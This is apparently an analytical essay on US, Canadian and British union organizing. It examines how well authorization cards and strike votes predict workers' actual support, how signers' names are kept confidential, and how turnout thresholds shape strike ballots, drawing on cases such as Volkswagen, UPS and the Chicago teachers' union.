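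Delay hurts the union mainly because, in the meantime, people leave, new employees arrive who never signed a card, and the employer holds more meetings. Turnover can explain a lot at Cemex, where about half the workforce changed in the four years after the election. Over six weeks it explains little in most workplaces, and it can't explain the 72 percent figure at all, since that figure compares the signatures and votes of the same people.

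Support can also fall much faster than turnover alone would explain. Mehta and Theodore describe a nursing home where 35 of 43 workers had signed cards when the union filed. The owner had a consultant in the building for five weeks. A week before the vote, the union could still count on 28 people. Nobody came to its meeting two days before the vote, and it lost 29 to 12, so at most about a third of the signers voted for it.

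### When Canadian provinces changed the rules

Several Canadian provinces have switched between recognizing unions on cards alone and requiring a vote every time. Researchers can therefore compare how the same unions fare in the same kinds of workplaces under both rules, which the US interviews did not allow. If every signer went on to vote for the union, requiring a vote would make almost no difference to how often unions with a card majority succeed.

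In a 2002 study of nine Canadian provinces between 1978 and 1996, the economist Susan Johnson estimated that requiring a vote, rather than relying on signed cards, lowered unions' success rate by about 9 percentage points. Chris Riddell's 2004 study found a larger effect in British Columbia, which required votes from 1984 and returned to card check in 1993. The success rate fell by about 19 points when votes became compulsory and rose by about the same amount when card check returned, so a general decline in support for unions is unlikely to explain the fall. Riddell also estimated that employers' opposition was about twice as effective when a vote was required.

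Canadian votes usually come within a couple of weeks of the union's application, so unions have much less time to lose signers than the six weeks that Chicago's organizers complained about. The drop in success is also smaller than the loss of signers in the 31-election study might suggest, partly because a success rate doesn't count the signers lost by unions that still win. A union with 75 percent signed, for example, can lose a fifth of its signers and still win.

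Neither study can fully separate the effect of signers changing their minds from the effect of unions choosing where to organize. A union that knows it must face a vote may avoid workplaces where it might lose, which would make the estimated effect too small. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reports that unions undertake more drives under card check and win more of them. British Columbia went back to compulsory votes in 2001 and to card check in 2022. The 2022 change will be harder to interpret because requests for union elections were also rising sharply in the United States at the time, with no change in the law there.

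### The auto workers' 70 percent rule

*Unelected Representatives* (Sherk 2016), a paper critical of unions, reports that a majority of workers at Volkswagen's plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee, signed cards for the United Auto Workers (UAW), and that both the company and the union expected the union to win. The union lost the February 2014 vote, 712 to 626. About 1,500 people were eligible to vote, so a majority meant at least 750 signers, and at least one in six of them did not vote for the union.

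Volkswagen had not fought the union and even let its organizers into the plant. But Tennessee politicians and outside groups campaigned against the union, and some suggested that it would put new work at the plant at risk. Card signers may therefore vote against a union even when their employer doesn't oppose it. The union lost a second vote at the plant in 2019, by 833 to 776.

In late 2023, the UAW began a campaign at non-union car plants with a stricter rule. Workers would make their drive public once 30 percent had signed cards and hold a rally with the union's president at 50 percent. They would ask the company for recognition only once 70 percent had signed and their organizing committee included workers from every shift and type of job. If the company refused, they would go to an election. Workers voted at Volkswagen in April 2024 and at the Mercedes-Benz plant near Tuscaloosa, Alabama,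 in May.

| Vote | Cards the union announced | Eligible workers | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen, 2014 | Majority | About 1,500 | 626 | 712 |
| Volkswagen, 2024 | Supermajority | About 4,300 | 2,628 | 985 |
| Mercedes, 2024 | Supermajority | About 5,100 | 2,045 | 2,642 |

The union did not publish exact card counts for 2024. If 70 percent of workers had signed at each plant, there were about 3,000 signers at Volkswagen and 3,600 at Mercedes. In that case, at most about 87 percent of signers voted for the union at Volkswagen and about 58 percent at Mercedes.

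Volkswagen stayed mostly neutral, while Mercedes held meetings against the union and replaced the plant's chief executive shortly before the vote. Some workers said they wanted to give the new chief executive a chance. Fifty years earlier, the 31-election study had also found that companies did well by telling workers that management had just changed. Two plants are too few to attribute the whole difference in results to how management behaved, especially as Volkswagen's workers had been through two earlier campaigns and had already heard most of the arguments.

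### What a large majority insures against

A union can legally file for an election with cards from 30 percent of workers, but on the 1962 figures it would then win fewer than one election in five. If it loses, the law bars another election in the same unit for a year, and the people who led the drive have revealed themselves to the employer without winning a union. Waiting to collect more cards does less harm, although the cards already signed age and the employer may find out about the drive.

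With 70 cards in a unit of 100, the union can lose 19 signers and still win on the votes of the other 51 alone. That margin is enough to cover people who signed to be polite, misunderstood the card, resigned or changed their minds, at about the rate the 31-election study found. It also covers some signers who are absent on the day of the vote.

The cushion gives much less protection when signers change their minds together. At the nursing home, 81 percent had signed, and the union still lost by more than two to one. Colleagues watch one another, so once a few prominent supporters go quiet, others may conclude that the union will lose and drop out too. This risk is presumably why the auto workers' rule included a committee on every shift as well as a signature threshold. Committee members can notice that people have stopped coming to meetings while there is still time to withdraw the petition.

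Treating 70 percent as a goal can also make the card count a less reliable guide to the vote. In a unit of 100, the first 50 people to sign probably want the union more than the next 20 do. Organizers under pressure to reach the target may visit reluctant workers repeatedly, and those who sign to end the visits are the most likely to vote no. Seventy cards collected that way can indicate less support than 60 from people who signed when first asked.

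## Who may see the names on cards and ballots

The union keeps the cards, so organizers know who has signed and can keep going back to a reluctant worker who has not. The employer has no right to find out who signed. In a union election, observers from both sides see who votes, but nobody learns how anyone voted.

| | Who signed a card | How each person voted in a union election |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague who asks for signatures | Knows about the people they asked | Does not know |
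| Union | Knows | Does not know, but its observers see who turns up |
| Labor board agent or neutral counter | Knows, for the cards the union hands in | Does not know |
| Employer | Has no right to know, but may guess or learn through a court case | Does not know, but its observers see who turns up |
| Public | Does not know | Learns only the totals |

Since 1966, the NLRB has also required employers to give the union the names and contact details of the workers who will vote. According to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank critical of card check, the board reasoned that people choose better when they have heard the arguments about representation. Organizers can also use the list to visit workers at home.

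### How the labor board handles the cards

Board agents follow the NLRB's *Representation Casehandling Manual* when they check a showing of interest. An employer that wants a check sends in an alphabetical payroll list of everyone in the proposed unit. If the list has fewer than 300 names, the agent looks up every signer. For longer lists, the agent may use a random sample that covers at least 300 names and at least a tenth of the list. If the employer sends no list in time, the agent accepts the union's estimate of the unit's size and assumes that every signer belongs to it.

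The employer never sees the cards. When the case closes, the agent returns paper cards to the union and deletes electronic copies. If the employer wants its payroll list back, the agent has to make sure the markings don't reveal who signed. Workers who no longer want their union get similar protection. When an employer asks for an election because some employees have said they no longer want the union, the board tells the union only that enough employees have said so.

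Looking up each name catches signers who work outside the unit and people who have signed twice. Forgery is harder to catch. Agents look for signatures in the same handwriting but otherwise presume them genuine, and don't routinely compare them with tax forms. Anyone who alleges forgery has seven days to produce evidence. The agent can then compare signatures with company records, question the supposed signers and take statements from whoever collected the cards. If the genuine cards cover less than 30 percent of the unit, the board dismisses the request for an election. Anyone who knowingly submits forged cards to a federal agency can also face up to five years in prison.

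This is a fairly light check, but at this stage the cards only lead to a vote, and a forged card doesn't count as a vote. When the cards alone decide recognition, a few forgeries could change the outcome.

### When names come out

Employers who can't get the names from the board may not investigate for themselves. Under the rules summarized in the NLRB's *National Telephone Directory Corp* (1995), an employer generally breaks the law if it questions employees about who signed cards or went to union meetings, spies on them to find out, or gives them the impression that it is spying. Courts have also refused to let employers get cards through freedom of information requests. One appeals court found it "entirely plausible" that people would hesitate to sign if their employer could see the card.

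The case concerned Dawn Casserly, whom the company had fired, allegedly for supporting a union. An organizer testified that Casserly had helped arrange a meeting where everyone present signed cards. The company's lawyer asked who had been there, and the organizer said she couldn't remember, but that the names were in her notes and on the cards. The judge ordered the union to produce them. The board overruled the judge two to one, holding that the right to confidentiality belongs to the signers and that a union can't waive it for them.

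The dissenting member thought this unfair to the company, because the organizer had raised the meeting herself and the company needed the names to test whether she was telling the truth. He suggested that the judge could warn the company against reprisals. The majority replied that the fear of their employer learning their names deters people from signing, and that most signers would not be in the hearing room to hear the warning. The company could still question a former employee who had attended, since the ruling protected only current employees.

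That protection has a large gap. When a union asks for a bargaining order, it uses the cards to prove it had a majority, so the employer can challenge each card, as in the Elmira discount store case. A worker who signed in confidence may therefore have to explain the signature in front of the employer's lawyers, perhaps years later.

Secrecy can also weaken a signer's legal position. An employer can hardly have fired someone for supporting the union if it did not know about that support, and its knowledge is easier to prove when the support was public. National Telephone Directory, for example, disputed that it had known about Casserly's activities.

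### How a neutral person counts the cards

If the employer agrees to a card check, the two sides can keep the names away from management by having an outsider do the count. FMCS's *Card Check Services*, from the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service, lists such counts among the agency's free services. A count usually goes like this:

1. The union and the employer agree on which jobs belong to the unit and who will count.
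2. The employer supplies a payroll list for the unit, and the union supplies the signed cards or copies of them.
3. The counter looks for each signer on the list and sets aside duplicates and cards from people who are not on it.
4. The counter divides the number of valid cards by the number of people on the list.
5. The counter tells both sides whether there is a majority, without saying who signed.

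The Pennsylvania Bureau of Mediation's *Voluntary Card Check* (2023) describes a card check for public employers. The bureau reports the number of employees, the number of matching cards and the percentage, for example 92 employees, 75 matching cards and 81.5 percent. For an in-person count, both sides must send an observer. They can also agree to a remote count, which neither side may watch.

But the bureau takes no responsibility for whether the signatures are genuine or the list is accurate. If an employer padded the list from 92 names to 151, the same 75 cards would no longer be a majority. The union needs to see the list before the count, and the employer needs a way to test suspicious signatures without seeing them all. An agreement can leave such problems to an arbitrator. *Privatizing Labor Law* (Cooper 2008) cites a survey in which about three quarters of agreements on card check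 or employer neutrality sent disputes to arbitration. According to the National Academy of Arbitrators' *Employer Neutrality and Card Checks*, the arbitrator may have to decide who belongs in the unit as well as count the cards.

New Mexico State University raised most of these issues after a count in 2022. It objected that the list was out of date, that misspelled names raised concerns about fraud, and that two union observers had been in the room, according to the state's labor board (PELRB, 2022). Neither side called witnesses at the hearing. If both sides agree in advance on a date for the list, a test for doubtful signatures and who may watch, they will have much less to argue about later.

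More identifying details on each card would make fraud harder but a leak more harmful. Cards for airline and railroad workers typically include an address, employee number and Social Security number, according to the National Mediation Board (NMB). Exact totals can also reveal who signed. If all 12 members of a team have signed, reporting "12 of 12" reveals that each of them did. Reporting only that a majority signed avoids this.

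### Pressure from colleagues and pressure from employers

When a neutral party counts the cards, the union still sees who signed, but the employer doesn't. Critics of card check therefore want a secret ballot, while its supporters think the campaign before the ballot does more harm than an open signature. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA)* (2013) describes a bill from each side, neither of which became law. The Employee Free Choice Act would have required the NLRB to certify unions on a majority of cards, and the Secret Ballot Protection Act would have forbidden employers to recognize a union without a secret ballot.

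Supporters of the ballot argue that workers usually sign cards in front of someone who wants them to, and that this person may push too hard or mislead them. The first point is hard to dispute. For the second, the Mackinac Center collects examples from a 2007 congressional hearing. A worker at a Freightliner plant testified that organizers had visited some of his colleagues at home five or more times. A Kaiser Permanente employee said that union agents had promised a vote if 30 percent signed, but the company recognized the union on the cards alone. In a separate NLRB case, a worker allegedly told a colleague that the union would come for her children and slash her tires if she didn't sign. The board let the election stand because the worker accused of making the threat was not acting for the union. These cases show that such pressure happens and that the law sometimes does little about it,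 but opponents of card check chose them, so they don't show how common the pressure is.

The last premise is that a secret ballot makes this pressure much less effective, because a worker can sign a card to get rid of the organizer and then vote no, whereas under card check there is no later vote. This is convincing, and some of the signers who vote against the union probably signed for that reason.

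Supporters of card check point out that employers control pay, schedules and jobs, and can campaign all day at work, where union organizers often can't enter. Brudney (2007), in *Neutrality Agreements and Card Check Recognition*, lists compulsory meetings, veiled threats and personal appeals from supervisors among the tactics that have worked well against unions. He argues that these tactics work more because managers have power over the listeners than because of what the managers say. Researchers disagree about how many votes the tactics change, as the conflicting analyses of the 31-election study showed.

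The supporters' final premise is that a secret ballot doesn't protect workers from this kind of pressure. It protects people from punishment for their own vote, but a threat to close the plant if the union wins applies to everyone, however they voted. A supervisor who talks to each worker alone can also often guess their views without seeing a ballot.

Eaton and Kriesky (2009), in *NLRB Elections versus Card Check Campaigns*, asked 430 workers who had been through one procedure or the other about both claims. Workers reported little undue union pressure in card check campaigns. In both procedures, management pressured workers to oppose the union considerably more than colleagues and organizers pressured them to support it. Workers in card checks had somewhat less information, but those who felt they knew too little tended not to sign, which partly answers the worry about uninformed signatures.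 The NewStandard, a news site, reported that management interference was twice as likely in ballot campaigns. Kriesky told the site that pressure from "the person who signs your paycheck" is not equivalent to pressure from colleagues and organizers.

The study's sponsor, American Rights at Work, had union backing. A more basic problem is that employers who accept a card check have often also promised to stay neutral, so the lower pressure may come from that promise and not from the cards. Public-sector workers in Bronfenbrenner's study for EPI also described much less intimidation during organizing, and most of the states in that sample used card check, but public employers may fight unions less anyway.

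Estimates of how often employers break the law during union elections vary widely. The Economic Policy Institute found that unions or workers had charged the employer with violating federal law in 41.5 percent of NLRB elections in 2016 and 2017. Those charges are accusations, so the figure overstates how much illegal conduct has been proved. *NLRB Union Elections Safeguard Workers' Rights*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, puts the share of elections without illegal employer activity at over 97 percent. The Heritage figure is hard to believe as a measure of what happened, because official records miss whatever workers were too frightened to report.

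The Heritage Foundation's *Workers Reject Card Checks, Favor Private Ballots in Union Organizing* also cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans wanted a worker's final choice to stay private. The poll is good evidence that people value privacy, but it doesn't settle how to protect workers from a campaign that works even when their choice is private.

A fast election keeps the ballot secret and leaves the employer little time to pressure workers, but it may not settle the dispute over card check. In Ontario, votes normally take place within five working days of a union's application. The Congressional Research Service reports a study of 3,564 applications there, in which unions' success rate fell from 72.7 to 64.3 percent after votes replaced cards. The drop fits two explanations. Critics of card check can say that the secret vote freed people who had signed under pressure, and supporters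 can say that five days were enough for employers to frighten some of the signers.

Workers could also send their cards straight to a neutral counter, so that neither the union nor the employer would know who had signed. This would relieve much of the pressure from colleagues, although an organizer could still stand over someone as they signed. Unions have a good reason not to work this way, because they use the names to decide whom to talk to next, whom to ask for help and where support is weak.

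### What a hidden count costs

A worker may be willing to walk out with 60 colleagues but not with six. If a neutral person holds 58 signatures and tells nobody, that worker doesn't learn how many others have signed. In *Passion and Reason in Labor Law*, Rogers (2012), who organized janitors before becoming a law professor, describes open support for a union as "stepping into an abyss." If others did not follow, the worker faced tense relations on the job and perhaps dismissal, but if they did, victory was often possible.

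Suppose one of ten workers will sign a list regardless, another will sign after seeing one signature, a third after seeing two, and so on. All ten sign if everyone can see the list, but only the first signs if it is hidden. Even an open list stops at one name if the second worker is on vacation. A conditional pledge solves part of this problem. If the tenth worker trusts whoever keeps the count, they can promise to act if nine others promise the same, without knowing how many already have.

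A condition can't replace everything people learn from names. Rogers argues that organizing changes what workers want rather than just adding up what they already wanted. People may come to believe something because others in their group believe it, so a respected colleague's name can persuade someone whom a total would not. Critics of card check call this same influence pressure, and I don't think any rule could allow all of the persuasion and none of the pressure.

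Publishing only the total is a compromise, but the employer can see the total too. A low total discourages people, and a high one may persuade some that the others will manage without them, as happened with the Hong Kong march.

Organizers usually deal with this by changing what they reveal as the drive grows. They begin with private conversations among people they trust and build a core group, then move fast once they ask more widely. A former hotel workers' organizer told Congress that card check drives often opened with a "blitz," in which teams visited workers at home before the company could react. The auto workers' union kept its drives quiet until 30 percent of a plant's workers had signed cards.

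Once the group is large enough, its members can publish their names together, for example in a letter that 35 people sign and release on the same morning. Nobody has to go first in public, and the employer has to deal with all of them at once. Colleagues who were waiting can see how many people signed and who they are. But a worker who signed a card in confidence has not agreed to sign a public letter, so organizers need to ask separately and hold the letter back if too few say yes. The core group's members also have to trust one another long before the group is large enough to protect them, because any of them could reveal the drive. The person who started it is exposed from the first conversation.

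### Secret votes and secret promises

If a union wins a recognition election by 60 votes to 40, the employer has to bargain with it. None of the 60 has to do anything else for the result to count, so their votes can stay secret forever.

A promise to strike is different because the employer sees who is missing on the first morning of the strike. Secrecy can protect the signers while they gather support, and permanently if they fall short and call the strike off. Once they walk out, their safety depends on how many others join them.

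Permanent secrecy would also make the promise harder to enforce. If 60 people promise in secret and 45 walk out, the 45 can't tell whether an absent colleague broke a promise or never made one. And no one could have called the other 15 the night before to ask whether they were still coming. Signers can solve this by sharing the list among themselves, but not with the employer, once it reaches the threshold. With 60 people holding a copy, though, they should expect it to leak and be ready to act soon after sharing it.

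## What a yes vote in a strike ballot commits a worker to

In June 2023, 97 percent of the UPS workers who voted in a Teamsters ballot authorized a strike. The union represented about 340,000 people at the delivery company, and their contract was due to expire on July 31. Nobody stopped work. The union and the company reached a deal six days before the contract expired, and 86 percent of voters accepted it in August.

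Like most US strike votes, the ballot only gave union leaders permission to call a strike. The leaders still had to decide whether to call one, and if they had, each driver and package handler would have had to decide whether to stay away from work. A worker who will walk out with 60 colleagues but not with six needs to know how many will walk out on the morning of the strike, and a 97 percent vote is only indirect evidence of that.

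Nearly identical votes at UPS have come before very different outcomes:

| Year | Voters who authorized a strike | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 95% | About 185,000 workers struck for 15 days |
| 2018 | 93% | Leaders ratified a contract that most voters had rejected |
| 2023 | 97% | The two sides settled before the deadline |

Teamsters members authorized a strike by a huge margin, but their leaders never called one, even after members rejected their employer's contract offer in 2018. According to Labor Notes' *What Message Does a 'Vote No' Campaign Send?* (2023), more than half the voters opposed the offer, but the union's constitution let leaders overrule a no vote of less than two thirds if fewer than half the members voted. Turnout was about 44 percent. The Teamsters dropped the rule in 2021.

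### Who decides what the vote means

US federal law does not require private-sector unions to hold strike votes. Unions hold them because their own constitutions require it, and the rules differ between unions. The United Auto Workers requires two thirds of those voting to say yes, and its national executive board must then approve the strike. Harvard University's *Who runs the strike authorization voting process?*, written for graduate students in a UAW local, explains that either the local or the national board can call the vote, and that no one but the union's officers monitors it.

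Employers have tried to change how strike votes work through bargaining. In the 1950s, the manufacturer Borg-Warner insisted on a contract clause under which all employees, including those outside the union, would vote by secret ballot on the company's last offer before any strike. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that an employer may propose such a clause but may not refuse to sign a contract without it, because how a union consults its members before a strike is an internal union matter.

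A union can also put a specific strike to the vote. *State Employees’ Union Authorizes Strike, Accuses Newsom Administration of Bad-Faith Bargaining* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the union for nearly 100,000 California state employees authorized a one-day strike for October 21. When the date and length are set, members know much better what they are approving, and leaders have less left to decide. *State Employees Strike for First Time in 25 Years* (Murphree, 2026) reported in early November that the state employees had struck. Its figure of 100,000 strikers matches the number of people the union represents, so it is probably not a count of those who stayed off work.

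British law comes closer to asking for a personal commitment. An employer can sue a union that calls a strike without a proper postal ballot, and the ballot paper must ask whether the voter is "prepared to take part" in a strike and warn that striking may break their employment contract. Someone who votes yes is therefore stating their own intentions, which few American ballots require. The vote still isn't binding, so a worker can vote yes and go to work on the day of the strike, or vote no and join it.

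A yes vote in a British strike ballot also expires. Under the Trade Union Act 2016 it lasted six months, after which the union had to ballot again. The Employment Rights Act 2025 extended this to 12 months for ballots opened since February 2026. An expiry date makes sense because workers may change their minds, which is also why old authorization cards are weak evidence.

Australia gives unions the least control over the strike vote. *Pre-Strike Ballots and Enterprise Bargaining Dynamics*, by Orchiston, Creighton and colleagues, describes how a union there must ask a federal tribunal for permission to hold a ballot, which an independent agent then runs. The application and the result are public, and the employer can object in court. Workers who strike without a successful ballot risk dismissal, and their union risks being sued.

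### Why almost everyone votes yes

CUPE 973 (2022), a Canadian union local, told its members that a strike mandate vote was "NOT a vote to go on strike." It added that a yes vote would very likely lead to a fair contract at the bargaining table. Many unions make this argument, which gives members who dread a strike a reason to vote yes.

David Doorey, a labor law professor at York University in Toronto, wrote *The Folly of Not Voting to Strike in Canadian Collective Bargaining Law* (2018) when his colleagues were considering a strike vote. He said that none of the full-time professors wanted to stop work, and that some thought voting no would make a strike less likely. He argued that a no vote would mainly make a bad contract more likely. In Ontario, workers cannot legally strike, or even work to rule, until a strike vote has passed, but the employer can lock them out or impose its final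 offer without such a vote. The employer therefore knows that a union that has not won a vote cannot legally respond with either tactic.

Doorey gives two examples. In 2012, the union for Toronto's outdoor workers skipped a strike vote to reassure a public still angry about an earlier garbage strike. It offered to accept a contract with no raise. The city refused and announced it would impose its own terms that let it hand garbage collection to a private company. The union gave in after winning small changes, and hundreds of its members lost their jobs. In 2014, the faculty at the University of Windsor also did not hold a strike vote at first, and the university said it would stop paying for their health insurance and pensions in July. The professors voted to strike in August, began a series of short strikes in September, and soon had a new agreement.

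Doorey chose these cases to make a point, and the point is stronger under Canadian law than in the United States, where workers can strike legally without a vote. The basic logic still applies there, though. Doorey estimates that about 95 percent of Canadian negotiations end without a stoppage, so a member who votes yes is far more likely to get a better contract than to go on strike.

A lopsided result is hard to interpret because some workers vote yes in the hope that the vote itself will make a strike unnecessary. Suppose two workplaces of 100 people each vote 90 to 10 in favor. In the first, 70 of the yes voters are ready to strike and 20 hope they won't have to. In the second, 30 are ready and 60 hope they won't have to. If the leaders then call a strike, 70 people may walk out at the first workplace and 30 at the second. An employer that understands this will expect fewer than 90 percent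 to strike, and so should a worker deciding whether to rely on the vote.

Unions also tend to avoid votes they expect to lose. Orchiston and colleagues note from British research that losing a ballot weakens a union's bargaining position, while winning one makes its threat more credible and counters the charge that leaders are acting without their members' support. Starting the ballot process can itself put pressure on an employer. Since unions avoid weak votes and hopeful members vote yes, results above 90 percent can be expected even when enthusiasm for a strike is modest. A result of 60 percent would be much more informative, because it would mean many members would not vote yes even to give their negotiators a threat to use.

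### Counting the people who did not vote

Turnout is more informative than the share of yes votes. A member who votes has at least spent a few minutes on the union's behalf, and a union that can get nearly everyone to vote can probably reach them again if it calls a strike.

In summer 2025, Air Canada's flight attendants voted on the question "Do you authorize the union to call a strike, if necessary?" Simply Voting's *Strike Vote 2025* (2025) lists 9,718 yes votes and 29 no votes. Of the 10,299 eligible voters, 94.6 percent voted and 94 percent voted yes. The flight attendants went on strike that August and for a time defied an order to return to work.

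*Majority Democratic Votes by Other UAW Academic Unions* (2021), a list compiled by the union campaign Student Researchers United, includes a 2015 vote by graduate workers at New York University. More than 1,100 of about 1,500 workers took part, and 95 percent of them voted yes. That makes about 1,045 yes votes, or 70 percent of all the workers, which is still a strong result. The university settled hours before the strike deadline.

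A strike vote can pass without yes votes from most of the workers a union represents. In early 2017, the union for Illinois state employees announced that its members had voted to authorize a strike, which it never called. Smith (2017), in *According to AFSCME's numbers, fewer than half of Illinois state workers voted*, calculated that at most 49 percent of all the workers the union represented had voted yes. Smith works for a group that campaigns against public-sector unions, and the union was entitled to report the vote by its own rules. But the share of all workers who voted yes is the better number for predicting how many would strike.

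### The wartime ballots

Measuring how often a yes vote leads to a strike requires a large set of ballots, including those forgotten because no strike followed. The US government created such a set during the Second World War.

Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act in June 1943, over President Roosevelt's veto, when coal strikes were threatening war production. A union that wanted to strike in a war industry had to give notice and wait 30 days, and the NLRB then held a vote. According to TIME, the ballot question was whether workers wanted to allow "an interruption of war production in wartime" because of their dispute. Most workers voted yes, even though the wording was likely to discourage them.

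The NLRB counted the votes, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) tracked the strikes. The figures for the law's first year come from the NLRB's *Ninth Annual Report of the National Labor Relations Board* and TIME, and those for 1945 come from BLS (1946).

| | July 1943 to June 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes or ballots voted on | 232 | 1,445 |
| Majorities for a strike | 203 | 1,249 |
| Yes share of votes | 71% | 84% |
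| Strikes that followed a ballot | 64 | 213 |
| Strikes per 100 yes majorities | 32 | 17 |

Even when the government ran the vote and the question was about as discouraging as possible, a strike followed fewer than one in three yes majorities in the first year. In 1945 a strike followed about one in six, although the yes share had gone up.

The NLRB found that in 85 of the 232 first-year disputes, the union was trying to influence a government agency, typically one that had delayed or refused a wage increase. Another 97 were ordinary disputes with employers over pay and conditions. The NLRB concluded that unions were using the ballots to publicize their demands, rally their members and pressure officials. After the NLRB refused one union a recognition election, the union argued that its strike majority proved it represented the workers. The NLRB would not accept a strike vote as a substitute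 for an election.

Unions filed 1,089 strike notices in the first year and withdrew 688 of them, some because they got what they wanted without a vote and others because they gave up.

Wartime conditions probably held the number of strikes down. The government could seize a plant after a stoppage, as it did 20 times in 1945, and strikers risked looking unpatriotic, so a peacetime yes vote might lead to a strike more often. But most wartime strikers ignored the ballots. BLS found that 34 of the 1,919 strikes in the second half of 1943 came after a government vote, and BLS (1945) put the figure for 1944 at 69, slightly over 1 percent of the total. Most of the 1943 stoppages were short, spontaneous walkouts that the unions had not authorized, by workers who did not wait 30 days for a ballot.

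The strikes that followed votes in 1945 involved an average of 3,454 workers, compared with 730 for all strikes that year, and the average striker was out for 20.5 days rather than 11. They made up 4.5 percent of strikes but caused nearly 40 percent of the working days lost. Large unions expecting a long strike had more reason to follow the legal procedure, so the voting may have had no effect on the size of the strikes. An average of 23 days passed between the vote and the walkout, which gave both sides time to settle and workers time to change their minds.

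### The guards outside the AI companies

On September 2, 2026, a union announced that security guards in California had authorized a strike. The guards protect the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies but work for contractors such as Allied Universal and Securitas. The guards had been bargaining for about five months. According to Stand for Security's *Union security officers rally in downtown San Francisco* (2026), a page from the union's own campaign, the contractors first offered a raise of 25 cents.

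*14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (The News International, 2026) uses the number of guards the union represents. Jones (2026), in *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage*, described about 80 guards and union representatives gathering to authorize the strike, while the union said the rally was to announce an authorization. Neither the headline nor the rally shows how many guards personally said yes.

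In late August, Allied Universal warned Anthropic that guards might walk out, and Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days. *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the guards' union said it knew nothing about a strike. The threat of a strike can evidently disrupt an employer's customers before anyone has voted on it.

The strike came 16 days after the announcement. The union called it on Tuesday, September 15, and that Friday thousands of guards across California walked off the job, asking for a path to a $30 minimum wage and better benefits, according to KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026). "Thousands" out of 14,000 could be a small minority or a large majority, so the strike shows that the authorization was serious but not how many guards kept to it.

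### How high to set the bar

A bare majority of those who vote can be a small part of the workforce, so some unions and governments require more. The table applies several rules to 1,000 eligible voters.

| Rule | Yes votes needed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes cast | 101 if 200 people vote |
| United Auto Workers, two thirds of votes cast | 134 if 200 people vote |
| Britain's 2016 turnout rule | 251 if 500 people vote |
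| Britain's 2016 rule for important public services | 400, with at least 500 voting |
| IG Metall, Germany | 750 |
| Chicago schools, under a 2011 Illinois law | 750 |

IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, set its own threshold. Its rules call for about 75 percent of the members in the dispute to approve an open-ended strike, but only about 25 percent to accept a settlement that ends it. The union wants three quarters of its members behind a strike for as long as it lasts, and that support is gone once a quarter would rather take the settlement. As a result, up to three quarters of the strikers can vote to stay out and still have to go back. The union often avoids the 75 percent vote because its short warning strikes don't need this kind of ballot.

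A government that wanted fewer strikes set the British thresholds. The Trade Union Act 2016 required at least half of those entitled to vote to take part. In important public services such as health and transport, at least 40 percent of all those entitled to vote also had to vote yes, so at a turnout of exactly 50 percent a union needed 80 percent of the votes.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 abolished the 40 percent test from February 2026. It also provides for the repeal of the 50 percent turnout rule, but lets ministers set the date, and they tied it to the introduction of electronic voting. A turnout below 50 percent therefore defeats a 2026 ballot only if the ballot opened before that repeal took effect.

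### When staying home beats voting no

When a strike ballot has a turnout rule, opponents can sometimes stop the strike only by not voting. Suppose the rule requires 50 percent turnout and 1,000 members can vote, of whom 450 want to strike, 100 are against and the rest don't care enough to return a ballot. If the 100 opponents vote, turnout is 55 percent and the strike wins by 450 to 100. If they don't vote, turnout is 45 percent and the ballot fails.

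Under a turnout requirement, voting no is the better choice only for opponents who might outnumber the supporters. Opponents who know they are a minority do better by not voting and hoping that enough indifferent workers also abstain. Employers can also work out that low turnout helps them. Australia has a similar requirement, and Orchiston and colleagues discuss deterring people from voting as one way employers there respond to ballots.

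The rule also makes the count less informative. A union that gets 450 votes for, none against and a turnout of 45 percent can't tell how many of the 550 who didn't vote were opposed, how many were busy and how many had moved house. If people vote at work, where others can see them, the rule may also make the ballot less secret, since anyone who turns up looks like a supporter.

A rule that measures yes votes against the whole group avoids this problem. If the union needs 750 yes votes, whether the 100 opponents in the example vote or stay home makes no difference, because the union is 300 short either way. But it counts indifferent people who don't vote as opponents, as the old rule for US airline elections did.

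### Practice votes in Chicago

Under the Illinois law of 2011, the Chicago teachers' union could strike only if three quarters of all its members in the schools voted for it, regardless of turnout. Jonah Edelman, whose education group had lobbied for the law, told a conference that summer that the union would never reach that threshold. He apologized after a video of his remarks spread.

The Chicago Teachers Union, whose new leaders had already been training representatives in the schools, responded by holding practice votes in the months before the official ballot. Labor organizers call such exercises structure tests. The practice votes required no sacrifice from members and had no legal effect, but they showed the union which schools had returned few ballots, where a representative was not talking to colleagues, and which groups of staff nobody had approached. Organizers could then go to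 those schools before the official ballot.

The union held the real vote in June 2012, before teachers left for the summer. Of 26,502 members, 23,780 voted yes and 482 voted no. The yes votes made up 98 percent of the votes cast and came from 90 percent of all members, above the 75 percent the union needed. The teachers went on strike on September 10 and stayed out for seven school days.

The threshold seems to have made the union stronger than an easier one would have. To win a simple majority of voters, the union could have concentrated on the schools where support was strongest and ignored the rest. But the teachers also had many reasons to be angry that year, including a canceled raise and a longer school day, so the law doesn't fully explain the result. Meeting the threshold also didn't commit the union to strike every time. In 2016, the members met it again, and the union settled just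 before its deadline.

British unions have faced a lower threshold and often missed it. The civil servants' union PCS won 86 percent of the votes in a 2018 pay ballot, but only about 42 percent of members took part. It tried again in 2019 and raised turnout to nearly 48 percent, which was still too low. In 2023, 84 percent of the nurses who voted in an England-wide ballot of the Royal College of Nursing wanted to keep striking. Turnout was 43 percent, so the vote failed and the strikes ended. Only about 36 percent of eligible nurses had voted yes, even though they had been through months of strikes and many had strong grievances.

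The difference may lie in how and where people voted. Chicago's teachers shared one employer and voted in their schools, where a representative could remind each of them. British law made unions mail paper ballots to members' homes, so a member whose address was out of date counted as not having voted. The nurses worked for many separate hospital trusts, and a single national count meant that low turnout at some trusts could block a strike at trusts where turnout was high. The nurses' earlier ballot counted each employer separately, and the union won the right to strike at many of them. A high threshold can push a union to organize better, but only if the union has people in the workplace who can find out who hasn't voted and ask them why.

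### A walkout vote without a union contract

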